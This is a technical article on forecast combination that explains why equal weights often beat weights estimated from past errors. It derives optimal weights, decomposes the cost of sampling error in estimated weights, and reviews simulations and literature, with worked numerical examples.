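# Estimated weights in forecast combination: when sampling error outweighs the gain over fixed weights

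## Weighted averages of forecasts and the two measures of their error

Forecast combination averages several forecasts of one quantity, such as next year's inflation, into a single forecast. A forecaster can fit the weights to the forecasts' past errors or fix them without using those errors, most simply by making them equal. On new data, equal weights often do as well as fitted weights or better. This is puzzling because the fitting could always have chosen equal weights. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, trace it back to the 1969 paper that started the field.

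In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They objected to keeping the better forecast and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains something useful, because its maker considered different variables or assumed a different relationship between them. They set the weights from past errors and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone.

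Averaging predates Bates and Granger. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits them with the first general analysis, but notes that they cited a 1963 article by Barnard in which a simple average of two forecasts had a smaller squared error than either. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, goes back to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of a regression coefficient, then judged it unusable because nobody knew the distribution of the errors. Much the same obstacle lies behind the modern puzzle, since the best weights would be easy to derive if anyone knew how the errors behave.

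### The error of a weighted average

Let y denote the outcome and f₁, …, f_K the K forecasts of it. The error of forecast i is the outcome minus the forecast, eᵢ = y − fᵢ. If inflation is 3.1% after a forecast of 2.6%, the error is 0.5 percentage points. A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero over many occasions, and the variance of its error then equals the expected squared error.

When two forecasts are unbiased, the covariance of their errors is the expected value of the product of those errors. It is positive when the forecasts tend to miss on the same side. They usually do, as Elliott (2011) explains in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, because a shock that nobody could foresee enters every forecaster's error. The error covariance matrix Σ has the error variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

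A combined forecast multiplies each forecast by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If the weights sum to one, the combined error is

y − (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

which is the same weighted average applied to the errors. The outcome itself has dropped out. It would not drop out if the weights summed to, say, 0.9, because a tenth of the outcome would then remain in the error. With fixed weights that sum to one, a combination of unbiased forecasts is therefore unbiased too.

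Squaring this error and taking its expected value brings in each variance times the square of its weight, and each covariance times twice the product of the two weights. For two forecasts, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the result is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances and σ₁₂ is the covariance. For any number of forecasts the matrix expression is w'Σw, where w now stands for the whole column of weights and w' for the same numbers laid out in a row. This is the *conditional squared error*, the expected squared error on a new case for given weights. "Conditional" refers to the weights only. Squared error given the information a forecaster has at a certain date is a different idea, which matters when error variances change over time.

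### Two forecasts with unequal variances

For example, two unbiased forecasts might have errors with variances 1 and 1.44 and covariance 0.6, which means standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The first forecast is better, but not by enough to make dropping the second an obvious choice.

| Weight on first forecast | Weight on second forecast | Conditional squared error | Excess over the minimum |
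|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.440 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.878 | 0.007 |
| 0.677 | 0.323 | 0.871 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.932 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.129 |

Equal weights give an error of 0.910, compared with 1 for the better forecast. The best weights, about two thirds and one third, reduce the error to 0.871. The *gain* G, the conditional squared error of equal weights minus the smallest attainable one, is therefore 0.039. Switching from the better forecast to the plain average achieves 0.090 of the possible 0.129 reduction in error without estimating anything.

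Each error can be split into a shared part and a private part. Suppose a common shock with variance 0.6 enters both errors, and the forecasts add independent mistakes of their own with variances 0.4 and 0.84. This gives the variances and covariance above. Because the weights add up to one, the common shock contributes 0.6 to the variance of the combined error whatever the weights are. The weights change only the contribution from the private mistakes, which is 0.310 under equal weights and 0.271 under the best ones. Elliott and Liao use the same decomposition in general form and point out that the common shock does not affect which weights are best.

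### The best weights

Finding the best weights means minimising w'Σw over all weights that sum to one. Let ι be a vector of ones, so that ι'w = 1 expresses the constraint, and let λ be the multiplier attached to it. Setting the derivative of w'Σw − 2λ(ι'w − 1) to zero gives

Σw = λι, and therefore w = λΣ⁻¹ι.

The constraint then pins down λ. The weights must sum to one, so λ = 1/(ι'Σ⁻¹ι), and the best weights and their squared error are

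w* = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι'Σ⁻¹ι) and V* = 1 / (ι'Σ⁻¹ι).

The second formula follows from the first, because multiplying Σw* = λι by the row of weights leaves λ. Bates and Granger solved the problem for two forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the solution to more than two in 1974, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022).

For two forecasts the weight on the first comes to

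w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

which in the example is 0.84/1.24 = 0.677. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, which is also the variance of the difference between the two forecasts.

Each row of Σw is the covariance between one forecast's error and the combination's error, so the condition Σw = λι means that these covariances are all equal at the best weights. If they were unequal, shifting a little weight from a forecast with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would reduce the squared error. In the example both covariances are 0.871, which equals V*.

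V* cannot exceed the error variance of the best single forecast, because putting all the weight on that forecast is one of the permitted choices. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the two are equal only if the covariance between the best forecast's error and every other forecast's error equals the best forecast's error variance. In the example, that covariance would have to be exactly 1, but it is 0.6. Unless this condition holds, even a clearly inferior forecast has some use in the combination.

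The less accurate forecast may have a negative weight, however. Claeskens and colleagues show that, for two forecasts, both best weights lie between zero and one only if the correlation of the errors is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In the example, that ratio is 0.83 and the correlation is 0.5. If the covariance rose from 0.6 to 1.1, the correlation would be about 0.92 and the best weights would be 1.42 and −0.42. Subtracting some of the second forecast would then cancel part of the error that the two share. Such weights are fine if Σ is known, but they rely heavily on a small difference between two very similar forecasts, which an analyst with a short record of past errors will measure badly.

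How much do wrong weights cost? Write any other weights as w = w* + d. Both sets sum to one, so the elements of d sum to zero. Expanding the squared error gives

w'Σw = V* + 2d'Σw* + d'Σd.

Every element of Σw* equals V*, so the middle term is 2V* times the sum of the elements of d, which is zero. What remains is

w'Σw = V* + (w − w*)'Σ(w − w*).

The excess error depends on the square of the distance from the best weights. With two forecasts, it is (w − w*)² times the variance of the difference between the errors, here 1.24. A weight that is off by 0.1 adds 0.012, and one that is off by 0.3 adds nine times as much, 0.112. Equal weights are off by 0.177, which gives the 0.039 in the table. The excess error rises slowly near w*, so roughly right weights are nearly as good as perfect ones. This favours estimated weights when they land close to w*, and equally favours equal weights when w* is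 not far from equal.

### Estimating the weights by regression

In practice, Σ has to be estimated from data. With records of the outcome and all K forecasts for T past periods, one can average the products of past errors to get an estimate Σ̂ and use it in the formula for w*. Granger and Ramanathan pointed out in 1984 that a least-squares regression of past outcomes on past forecasts yields the same weights. They considered three versions of this regression, which Wang and colleagues write as follows, with ε for the residual.

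| Regression | Equation | Coefficients to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With intercept | y = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + ε | K + 1 |
| Without intercept | y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + ε | K |
| Without intercept, weights summing to one | y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + ε, with w₁ + w₂ + … = 1 | K − 1 |

The sum-to-one regression is the one that reproduces the Bates and Granger weights. With two forecasts this is easy to see. Replacing the second weight by 1 − w and rearranging turns the regression into

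y − f₂ = w(f₁ − f₂) + ε,

a regression with a single slope. The left side is the second forecast's error, and f₁ − f₂ is the second error minus the first. The slope is therefore the average product of e₂ and e₂ − e₁, divided by the average square of e₂ − e₁. That is the formula for w* with sample averages in place of the true variances and covariance. The argument is no different for larger K: the residual is the combined error, its average square is w'Σ̂w, and least squares picks the weights that make this as small as possible.

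The other two regressions are more flexible. An intercept removes a constant bias, such as that of a forecaster who is always half a point too low. Elliott makes the same correction in the sum-to-one case by adding the average combined error to the forecast. Dropping the sum-to-one constraint allows the combination to scale the forecasts up or down, which can help even when every forecast is unbiased. For example, a single forecast might equal the predictable part of the outcome, with a mean square of 4, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Multiplying this forecast by 0.8 reduces the avoidable squared error from 1 to 0.8, because the noise it removes outweighs the bias it introduces.

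Granger and Ramanathan recommended the regression with an intercept and no constraint, whether or not the forecasts were biased. Clemen reports that other researchers soon contested this advice using theory, real data and simulations. He also notes that the regression idea had precursors, including a 1967 paper by Crane and Crotty. Wang and colleagues cite De Menezes and co-authors, who later warned that anyone running the unrestricted regression needs to check whether the series is stationary (whether its statistical behaviour is stable over time), whether the forecast errors are correlated from one period to the next, and whether the forecasts are so similar that the regression cannot separate their contributions.

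Each regression in the table contains the one below it as a special case, so the version with an intercept always fits past data at least as well as the other two. A better fit is therefore no evidence that it will forecast better. It also has two more coefficients to estimate than the sum-to-one version, which adds sampling error to its forecasts.

### Past data, a new case, and all the samples one might have drawn

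The *in-sample squared error* is the average squared error of the combination on the data used to estimate its weights. For weights that sum to one, it equals w'Σ̂w. Regression weights minimise this error by construction, while the best weights minimise w'Σw. The two sets of weights differ because the estimated covariance matrix Σ̂ differs from the true matrix Σ.

Suppose that, for the same two forecasts, the squared errors over twenty past periods averaged 0.8 for the first and 1.6 for the second, while the products of the errors averaged 0.7. The true values are still 1, 1.44 and 0.6. Differences of this size are common in twenty periods. For normally distributed errors with a true variance of 1, the average square over twenty independent periods has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The regression weight on the first forecast is then (1.6 − 0.7)/(0.8 + 1.6 − 1.4) = 0.9. The fitted combination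 has a lower squared error than equal weights in sample, 0.79 compared with 0.95, but a higher expected squared error on a new case, 0.932 compared with 0.910.

The two comparisons differ only in their data. The first forecast was somewhat lucky in those twenty periods and the second somewhat unlucky, and the regression did not distinguish that luck from a lasting difference in quality. Elliott and Liao show the same thing with real forecasts of US GDP growth from the long-running quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters. In sample, averaging had a larger squared error than the estimated weights in every group, as the algebra guarantees. Out of sample, averaging did better in roughly half of the groups.

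In the two-forecast example, an estimated weight has a lower conditional squared error than equal weights if it is closer to 0.677 than 0.5 is, which means between 0.5 and about 0.855. A sample that gives a weight of 0.6 leads to a squared error of 0.878, which is lower than with equal weights, while one that gives 0.9 leads to a higher error of 0.932. Someone with only one sample can't tell whether its estimate is close enough, because they don't know the value 0.677.

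A second measure, the *unconditional squared error*, therefore averages the expected squared error on a new case over the samples from which the weights might have been estimated. If the only possible samples were the two just mentioned, and they were equally likely, the unconditional squared error of regression weights would be the average of 0.878 and 0.932, or 0.905. The conditional measure applies to a particular set of weights, while the unconditional measure applies to a procedure for obtaining weights, such as running the sum-to-one regression on the last twenty periods. Equal weights are the same in every sample, so both measures of their error equal 0.910.

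If Σ were known, the distinction between the two measures would not matter, because using w* every time minimises both. When Σ is unknown, the choice is between procedures for setting the weights. A procedure that comes close to w* in most samples can still do worse on average than another if it misses badly in the rest, because the excess error grows with the square of the miss. Elliott notes that regression weights, which come from putting estimates into the formula for w*, are optimal only in the limit of unlimited data, and that many other estimators share this property, including ones that pull the weights towards equality. The formula is therefore not necessarily the best procedure in small samples.

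If the forecasts are unbiased, Σ is stable, and the new errors are independent of the data used to estimate the weights, then the expected in-sample squared error of regression weights is at most V*, and their unconditional squared error on a new case is at least V*. The first bound holds because regression weights fit the sample at least as well as w*, whose in-sample squared error is V* on average. The second holds because no weights that sum to one can do better than V* on a new case. The in-sample figure is therefore too optimistic, both because it tends to understate the error of even the best weights and because the estimated weights do worse than the best weights on new cases.

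The *estimation cost* C is the amount by which the unconditional squared error of regression weights exceeds V*. It depends mainly on the number of forecasts and the length of the record. The squared error of equal weights exceeds V* by the gain G, so regression weights have the lower unconditional squared error when C is smaller than G. In the example, C has to be below 0.039, or about 4.5% of V*.

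## How expected squared error splits up when the weights are random

Regression weights depend on which past periods are in the sample. Across possible samples, the estimated weight vector ŵ has an average, Eŵ, and a covariance matrix, Σ_ww, which describes how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The unconditional squared error depends on both.

### Weights that are independent of the new errors

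The algebra is simplest when the weights are independent of the errors on the new case. Once a sample has produced ŵ, the expected squared error is then the same as for fixed weights with those values:

ŵ'Σŵ = V* + (ŵ − w*)'Σ(ŵ − w*).

The distance from the best weights consists of an average miss, which is the same for every sample, and a deviation from that average, which is not:

ŵ − w* = (Eŵ − w*) + (ŵ − Eŵ).

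Putting this into the quadratic gives two squares and a cross product. The cross product, 2(Eŵ − w*)'Σ(ŵ − Eŵ), averages zero over the samples because ŵ − Eŵ does. This leaves

unconditional squared error = V* + (Eŵ − w*)'Σ(Eŵ − w*) + tr(Σ_ww Σ).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements. Here it equals the total from multiplying each entry of Σ_ww by the matching entry of Σ and adding the products.

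The loss from the average miss is (Eŵ − w*)'Σ(Eŵ − w*), and the loss from variation is tr(Σ_ww Σ). Equal weights do not vary, so their only loss is from the average miss, which equals the gain G. Unbiased regression weights have no average miss, so their estimation loss C comes entirely from variation. C grows with the number of forecasts and shrinks as the record gets longer.

Regression weights that sum to one are unbiased if the forecast errors are jointly normal and independent from one period to the next. The combined error at the best weights has the same covariance with every individual error, so it is uncorrelated with the differences between the errors, which are the explanatory variables in the sum-to-one regression. Under joint normality, it is also independent of those differences, so least squares gives unbiased coefficients.

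For two forecasts, let v be the variance of the difference between their errors, ŵ the estimated weight on the first forecast, and w* the best weight on it. Bias in the estimated weight adds v(Eŵ − w*)² to the expected squared error, and variation in it adds v·var(ŵ). In the example with error variances of 1 and 1.44, v was 1.24 and the best weight was 0.677. Two equally likely samples gave weights of 0.6 and 0.9. Their average is 0.75, so the bias is 0.073, which adds 0.007. Their variance is 0.0225, which adds 0.028. Adding both to V* = 0.871 gives 0.905, the same as the average of the two conditional squared errors.

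If the estimated weight is unbiased, regression does better than equal weights when the standard deviation of its weight is smaller than the distance between w* and one half, which is 0.177 here. If the standard deviation exceeds 0.323, the combination does worse than the better forecast alone.

Claeskens and colleagues show the same thing with a graph of squared error against the average weight on the first forecast. With independent weights, the curve for random weights has the same shape as the curve for fixed weights and reaches its minimum at the same average weight, w*, but it is higher everywhere by the loss from variation. Equal weights are fixed, so their error is on the lower curve, and they can beat estimated weights that are exactly right on average. According to Wang and colleagues, Blanc and Setzer used the same trade-off in 2020 to explain why equal weights often work well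 in practice.

Some weights incur both losses. One common method ignores the covariances and weights each forecast by the inverse of its estimated error variance. In the example, the true variances would give the first forecast a weight of 1.44/2.44 = 0.590. This weight raises expected squared error by 0.009 above the minimum, compared with 0.039 for equal weights, and the analyst has to estimate only two variances.

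Claeskens and colleagues give an upper limit on the squared error when the variances are known and the covariances are ignored. The limit is V* times (λ₁ + λ_K)²/(4λ₁λ_K), where λ₁ and λ_K are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the errors. For two forecasts with correlation ρ, this factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.33 in the example. The actual squared error in the example is 1.01 times V*, so the limit can be much too high.

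### Weights that are related to the new errors

The formula holds if, whatever the past data were, the new errors have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which is a weaker condition than full independence. The condition fails if a forecaster who has been too optimistic tends to remain so, or if a forecaster's recent accuracy helps to predict their accuracy next time. It also fails if a forecast neglects useful information in past data, because that information then helps to predict its next error.

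Claeskens and colleagues expect weights and forecasts to be correlated in most applications, because they usually come from the same data. Their general result covers this situation. They treat the outcome as a constant and work with the forecasts, but the derivation carries over to a random outcome if one works with the errors. Let e be the vector of new errors and u = ŵ − Eŵ the deviation of the weights from their average. The combined error is

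ŵ'e = (Eŵ)'e + u'e.

If every forecast is unbiased, (Eŵ)'e averages zero. The average of u'e is the sum of the covariances between each weight and the new error of its forecast. This sum is the trace of Σ_we, the matrix of covariances between weights and new errors. Claeskens and colleagues use tr Σ_wy instead, where y stands for the forecasts. It has the opposite sign because an error is the outcome minus the forecast. Unless the trace is zero, the combination is biased even though every forecast is unbiased.

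For two forecasts, the trace is the covariance c between the weight on the first forecast and the difference e₁ − e₂. Suppose that, in the example, e₁ − e₂ averages 0.2 on new cases after a sample that gives a weight of 0.9, and −0.2 after one that gives 0.6. The combined error then averages 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, because the analyst tends to put more weight on the first forecast when its error will be unusually high relative to the second's.

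This bias of the combination is distinct from bias in the weights, which occurs when Eŵ differs from w*. Equal weights usually differ from w*, but they give an unbiased combination whenever the forecasts are unbiased. Regression weights can equal w* on average and still give a biased combination if they are correlated with the new errors.

In the example, the squared bias is only 0.0009. It can't exceed v·var(ŵ), and if the correlation between the weight and e₁ − e₂ is r, it equals r² times that limit. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be less than a tenth of the limit. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) show in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that, for any number of unbiased forecasts, the squared bias is at most the sum of the variances of the forecasts times the sum of the variances of the weights. Reducing the variances of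 the weights therefore also lowers the limit on the bias.

To get the unconditional squared error, square the combined error and take its expected value:

E(ŵ'e)² = (Eŵ)'Σ(Eŵ) + 2(Eŵ)'d + δ,

where d now stands for the vector E(ee'u), and δ for the number E[(u'e)²]. This is the central proposition of Claeskens and colleagues. It requires only that the forecasts are unbiased, that the weights sum to one and that the moments exist. Because (Eŵ)'Σ(Eŵ) equals V* plus the loss from the average miss, the result can also take the form

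unconditional squared error = V* + (Eŵ − w*)'Σ(Eŵ − w*) + 2(Eŵ)'d + δ.

δ already includes the squared bias of the combination, so it does not need a separate term. Subtracting the squared bias from the unconditional squared error gives the variance of the combined error.

The elements of d are third-order moments, averages of products of two errors and a weight. They are zero if the error covariances on the new case do not depend on the estimated weights. If accuracy persists, however, a sample that gives the first forecast a high weight tends to come before a case in which that forecast does well. With an average weight of one half, 2(Eŵ)'d is the covariance between the first forecast's weight and e₁² − e₂². Persistence makes this covariance negative, so the estimated weights do better than the independent case would suggest. Claeskens and colleagues state in their abstract that random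 weights increase the variance of the combination, but they acknowledge in the article that this is not always so.

A nonzero d also changes which average weights are best. Suppose one could move Eŵ while leaving the deviations u as they are. Minimising the squared error over all Eŵ that sum to one gives the condition Σ(Eŵ) + d = λι, where λ is again a multiplier. Solving it and applying the constraint leads to

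w** = Σ⁻¹ι(1 + ι'Σ⁻¹d)/(ι'Σ⁻¹ι) − Σ⁻¹d,

which equals w* when d is zero. For two forecasts it simplifies to

w** = w* − cov(ŵ, (e₁ − e₂)²)/v.

The best average weight on the first forecast is thus below w* if high weights on it tend to come just before large disagreements between the two forecasts. The squared disagreement might average 1.44 after a sample that gives a weight of 0.9, and 1.04 after one that gives 0.6. The covariance is then 0.03, and w** is 0.653 instead of 0.677. Moving the average weight from w* to w** would reduce the squared error by only 0.0007. To make this change, an analyst would also have to estimate d, which is no easier than estimating Σ.

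Claeskens and colleagues consider three special cases, in all of which d is zero and w** is therefore equal to w*.

| Assumption about weights and new errors | δ for any number of forecasts | δ for two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No skewness in their joint distribution | E[(u'e)²] | E[(ŵ − Eŵ)²(e₁ − e₂)²] |
| Joint normality | tr(Σ_ww Σ) + (tr Σ_we)² + tr(Σ_we Σ_we) | v·var(ŵ) + 2c² |
| Independence | tr(Σ_ww Σ) | v·var(ŵ) |

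Under joint normality with two forecasts, if the weights are correlated with the new errors in a way that biases the combination, this adds twice the squared bias to the expected squared error. With three or more forecasts, the two extra terms can have a negative sum. The working paper by Claeskens and colleagues transposes the last Σ_we in the general formula, which contradicts its own result for two forecasts. Even without skewness, a large enough δ makes the combination worse than a single forecast, so the guarantee that V* never exceeds the best forecast's error variance does not extend to estimated weights.

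Zou and colleagues split the expected squared error using the forecasts instead of the errors. They add the variance of the outcome, the squared bias of the combination and the variance of the combined forecast, then subtract twice the covariance between the combined forecast and the outcome. This covariance is present even with fixed weights, because any useful forecast tends to move with the outcome, but Zou and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the weights. Working with errors puts the covariance inside Σ, which makes it easier to see what estimating the weights adds. Zou and colleagues also use "conditional" to mean that the forecasts are given, not the weights.

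Adding an intercept w₀ to the combined forecast reduces the average combined error by Ew₀, so it removes the bias only if Ew₀ equals tr Σ_we. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that an intercept absorbs the bias, but a fitted intercept may not meet this condition. Least squares sets the intercept so that the past combined errors average zero, and the weights may be related differently to past errors than to new ones.

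Estimating the intercept also adds sampling error. The average of twenty independent errors, each with a variance of 0.87, has a variance of about 0.04, which is much larger than the squared bias of 0.0009 in the example. Zou and colleagues find a similar trade-off when the forecasts are given and the expected outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of the forecasts. The combined forecast from the regression with an intercept is then unbiased, but its variance is at least as large as that of the combined forecast from either of the two regressions without an intercept.

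### A simulation with thirty observations

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to sampling error in the weights and support this with a small simulation. Their data come from a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two:

z_t = φ₁z_{t−1} + φ₂z_{t−2} + ε_t.

One forecast uses only the latest value and the other only the value before it. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, restate the main result that, if the best weight is one half, equal weights have a lower mean squared error on new data than estimated weights, by roughly the average squared gap between the two combined forecasts. This gap is (ŵ − ½)(f₁ − f₂), so its average square measures the error added when the estimated weight differs from one half. Smith and Wallis judged the effect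 small but sufficient to explain the puzzle. Frazier and colleagues object that the argument relies on the best weight equalling the fixed one.

Claeskens and colleagues used the same design and added cases in which the best weight is not one half. They gave the shocks ε a variance of 1 and drew thirty observations, which yield 28 pairs of past errors, and one more to forecast. The forecasts were ρ₁z_T and ρ₂z_{T−1}, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the true correlations between values one and two periods apart, so they had to estimate only the weights. They repeated the experiment a million times for each choice of φ₁ and φ₂ and compared equal weights, regression weights and inverse-variance weights.

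The table below compares some of their results with V*, which follows from φ₁ and φ₂. The last three columns show how much each combination's squared error exceeds V*.

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Best weight on first forecast | V* | Equal weights | Regression weights | Inverse-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.032 | 0% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.020 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
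| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.28 | 1.411 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.06 | 1.009 | 6.7% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.21 | 1.614 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.16 | 2.205 | 22.7% | 3.6% | 5.2% |

Using regression weights adds almost the same amount to the expected squared error in every row, while using equal weights adds anywhere from nothing to almost a quarter of V*. Which method does better therefore depends mostly on how much the best weight improves on equal weights. When φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, the two forecasts are equally accurate and the best weight is exactly one half. Claeskens and colleagues tried thirteen such cases, and regression weights had a squared error 3.5% to 4.0% higher than equal weights in all of them. In the last row of the table, regression weights have a squared error 15.6% lower than equal weights. At φ₂ = −0.7, the gain over equal weights and the error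 added by estimation cancel out.

Claeskens and colleagues say that, with φ₁ fixed at 0.5, both kinds of estimated weights generally give a smaller squared error than equal weights. Their figures support this for inverse-variance weights, which do better than equal weights in ten of the thirteen cases and are never more than 0.5% worse. Regression weights do better than equal weights in only six cases, one of them by 0.0001. These results fit Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the covariances when estimating weights. But regression weights have the lowest squared error of the three in the last row of the table, where inverse-variance weights remain too far from the best weights.

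The weights can have a large variance and still cause only a small loss. When φ₁ and φ₂ are both 0.4, v is 0.63 and δ is 0.038. If the weights were independent of the new errors, this would imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the weight on the first forecast. When φ₁ and φ₂ are both 0.1, δ is again 0.038, but v is only 0.022, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 under the same assumption. The regression weight is then almost arbitrary. Its average is also 0.67 instead of 0.5, but this bias adds less than 0.001 to the loss. The two forecasts are so alike that past errors give little information about the right weight, but for the same reason a wrong weight does little harm. Large swings in estimated weights are therefore weak evidence against a combination unless the forecasts differ noticeably.

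Estimating the weights may matter less in large samples. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022), Zischke and co-authors find that it adds no first-order bias or variability to the measured performance.

The squared bias of the combination was negligible in every case because the simulation design makes the expected error zero. Reversing the sign of every observation leaves the estimated weights unchanged, since they depend only on products of errors, but it reverses the sign of the new errors and therefore of the combined error. Both versions of the data are equally likely, so the combined error averages exactly zero, and the small averages that Claeskens and colleagues report are simulation noise. The errors of real forecasters who stay too optimistic for several periods lack this symmetry, so the bias could be larger for them.

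The third-order moments affect the simulation results, but a mistake in the working paper makes them look smaller than they are. For two forecasts, 2(Eŵ)'d is twice the average product of ŵ − Eŵ, e₁ − e₂ and the error of a combination with weights fixed at Eŵ. The working paper includes the factor of 2 in its general proposition but omits it from its two-forecast formula. Its tables attribute the remaining discrepancy to simulation error, but the discrepancy is often close to the half of the term that the formula omits.

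With regression weights and φ₁ = φ₂ = −0.9, for example, the reported third-order contribution is 0.050 and the discrepancy is 0.054. Chance would typically produce a discrepancy of about 0.006 in a million runs. Restoring the factor of 2 reduces the discrepancy to 0.004. The missing factor does not affect the comparisons between the three kinds of weights, because they use the simulated errors directly.

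The correction changes how much the variation of the weights adds to expected squared error. In that example, the third-order contribution becomes 0.100, more than twice the 0.044 from δ. For inverse-variance weights with φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = −0.9, it is −0.020, which slightly more than cancels a δ of 0.017. Those weights are related to the new errors in a way that reduces expected squared error, so their variation does not increase it on balance.

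## What it costs to estimate weights from past errors

In the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, the estimation cost C of regression weights was almost the same share of V* for every pair of forecasts. A standard property of least squares explains why. If the forecast errors have mean zero, are jointly normal and are independent across periods, C depends only on V*, the number of forecasts K and the number of past periods T.

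### Deriving the cost

As with two forecasts, replacing the last weight by one minus the others turns the sum-to-one problem into a regression of one forecast's error on its differences from the other errors:

e_K = w₁x₁ + … + w_{K−1}x_{K−1} + u.

Here xᵢ = e_K − eᵢ, and u is the combined error. The regression has K − 1 slopes and no intercept, and any forecast can be the Kth.

At the best weights, u has variance V* and is independent of the differences, so the estimated slopes are right on average. With two forecasts there is one slope. Given the differences in the sample, its estimate has variance V*/Σx², where Σx² is the sum of the T squared differences. An error in the slope raises the expected squared forecast error by the square of that error times v, the variance of the difference, so the expected increase for that sample is V*·v/Σx². The ratio Σx²/v is a sum of T squared standard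 normal variables, and the reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(T − 2). Estimating the weights for two forecasts therefore raises the expected squared forecast error by V*/(T − 2).

For more forecasts, let X be the table of past differences, with T rows and K − 1 columns, and let Ω be the covariance matrix of the differences. The slopes have covariance matrix V*(X'X)⁻¹, and the expected cost for that sample is V* tr(Ω(X'X)⁻¹). Over all samples, X'X follows a Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared, and its inverse averages Ω⁻¹/(T − K). Ω cancels, leaving an identity matrix with K − 1 ones on its diagonal:

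C = V*(K − 1)/(T − K).

The denominator is T − K rather than T because the forecasts hardly disagree in some samples, which can produce very bad weights. The average loss from estimating the weights is finite only if T exceeds K. The table gives C as a percentage of V*.

| Forecasts combined | T = 20 | T = 40 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

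Investors face the same problem when they look for the portfolio with the smallest variance, with asset returns in place of forecast errors. *Estimating the global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (Kempf and Memmel, 2006) derives the exact distributions of the estimated portfolio weights. *Dominating Estimators for the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (Frahm and Memmel, 2008) restates the resulting increase in variance as V*(K − 1)/(T − K − 1). The denominator has an extra 1 because investors also have to estimate the average returns. With 50 assets and 100 monthly observations, estimating the weights doubles the variance.

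Claeskens and colleagues also subtracted the average errors when they estimated Σ from their 28 pairs. The formula with the extra 1 then implies that estimating the weights adds 1/25 of V*, or 4.0%, to the error variance for every pair of forecasts. Their results for equally accurate forecasts are at or slightly below this figure, which is unsurprising because the errors in their design are not independent over time.

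Chapter 4 of Blanc's doctoral thesis, *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (2016), gives general formulas for the covariance matrix of the weights and the expected error on new data. Estimating the weights adds the same error under these formulas as under Frahm and Memmel's. However, the thesis's separate formula for two forecasts has a sign error. It multiplies the variance of the weight by σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation of the errors, but the general formula requires −2ρσ₁σ₂. For the two forecasts with variances 1 and 1.44 and covariance 0.6, this mistake would raise the added error at T = 20 from 0.051 to 0.150. When Blanc then simplifies the formula for regression weights, the last line omits V*.

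The accuracy lost by estimating the weights depends strongly on whether the forecast errors are normal. If they follow a multivariate t distribution, large errors and large disagreements between forecasts tend to occur in the same periods, and those periods dominate the regression. In large samples, the loss is a third larger than under normality with ten degrees of freedom, and twice as large with six.

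Under normality, no unbiased estimator of the weights has a smaller variance than least squares, a result that Frahm and Memmel credit to Kempf and Memmel. Only a biased estimator can therefore reduce the loss from estimation error. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, draw on work by Yang on the loss that even the best possible method incurs in the least favourable case, without assuming unbiased forecasts or stable errors. For weights restricted to a convex set, such as non-negative weights that sum to one, this loss is of order K·log(1 + T/K)/T when T exceeds K². Apart from the logarithm, that is the same rate as for least squares. The loss is much smaller, of order log(K)/T, when the aim is only to match the best single forecast.

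### How the fit to past data misleads

The same regression shows how far the in-sample squared error understates the error on new data. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by V* gives a chi-squared variable with T − K + 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than T for each estimated slope. The expected in-sample squared error is therefore

V*(T − K + 1)/T.

For the two forecasts in the example and twenty past periods, the expected squared errors are as follows.

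| Combination | Data | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weights | The sample that produced them | 0.827 |
| Best weights | Past or new | 0.871 |
| Equal weights | Past or new | 0.910 |
| Regression weights | A new case | 0.919 |

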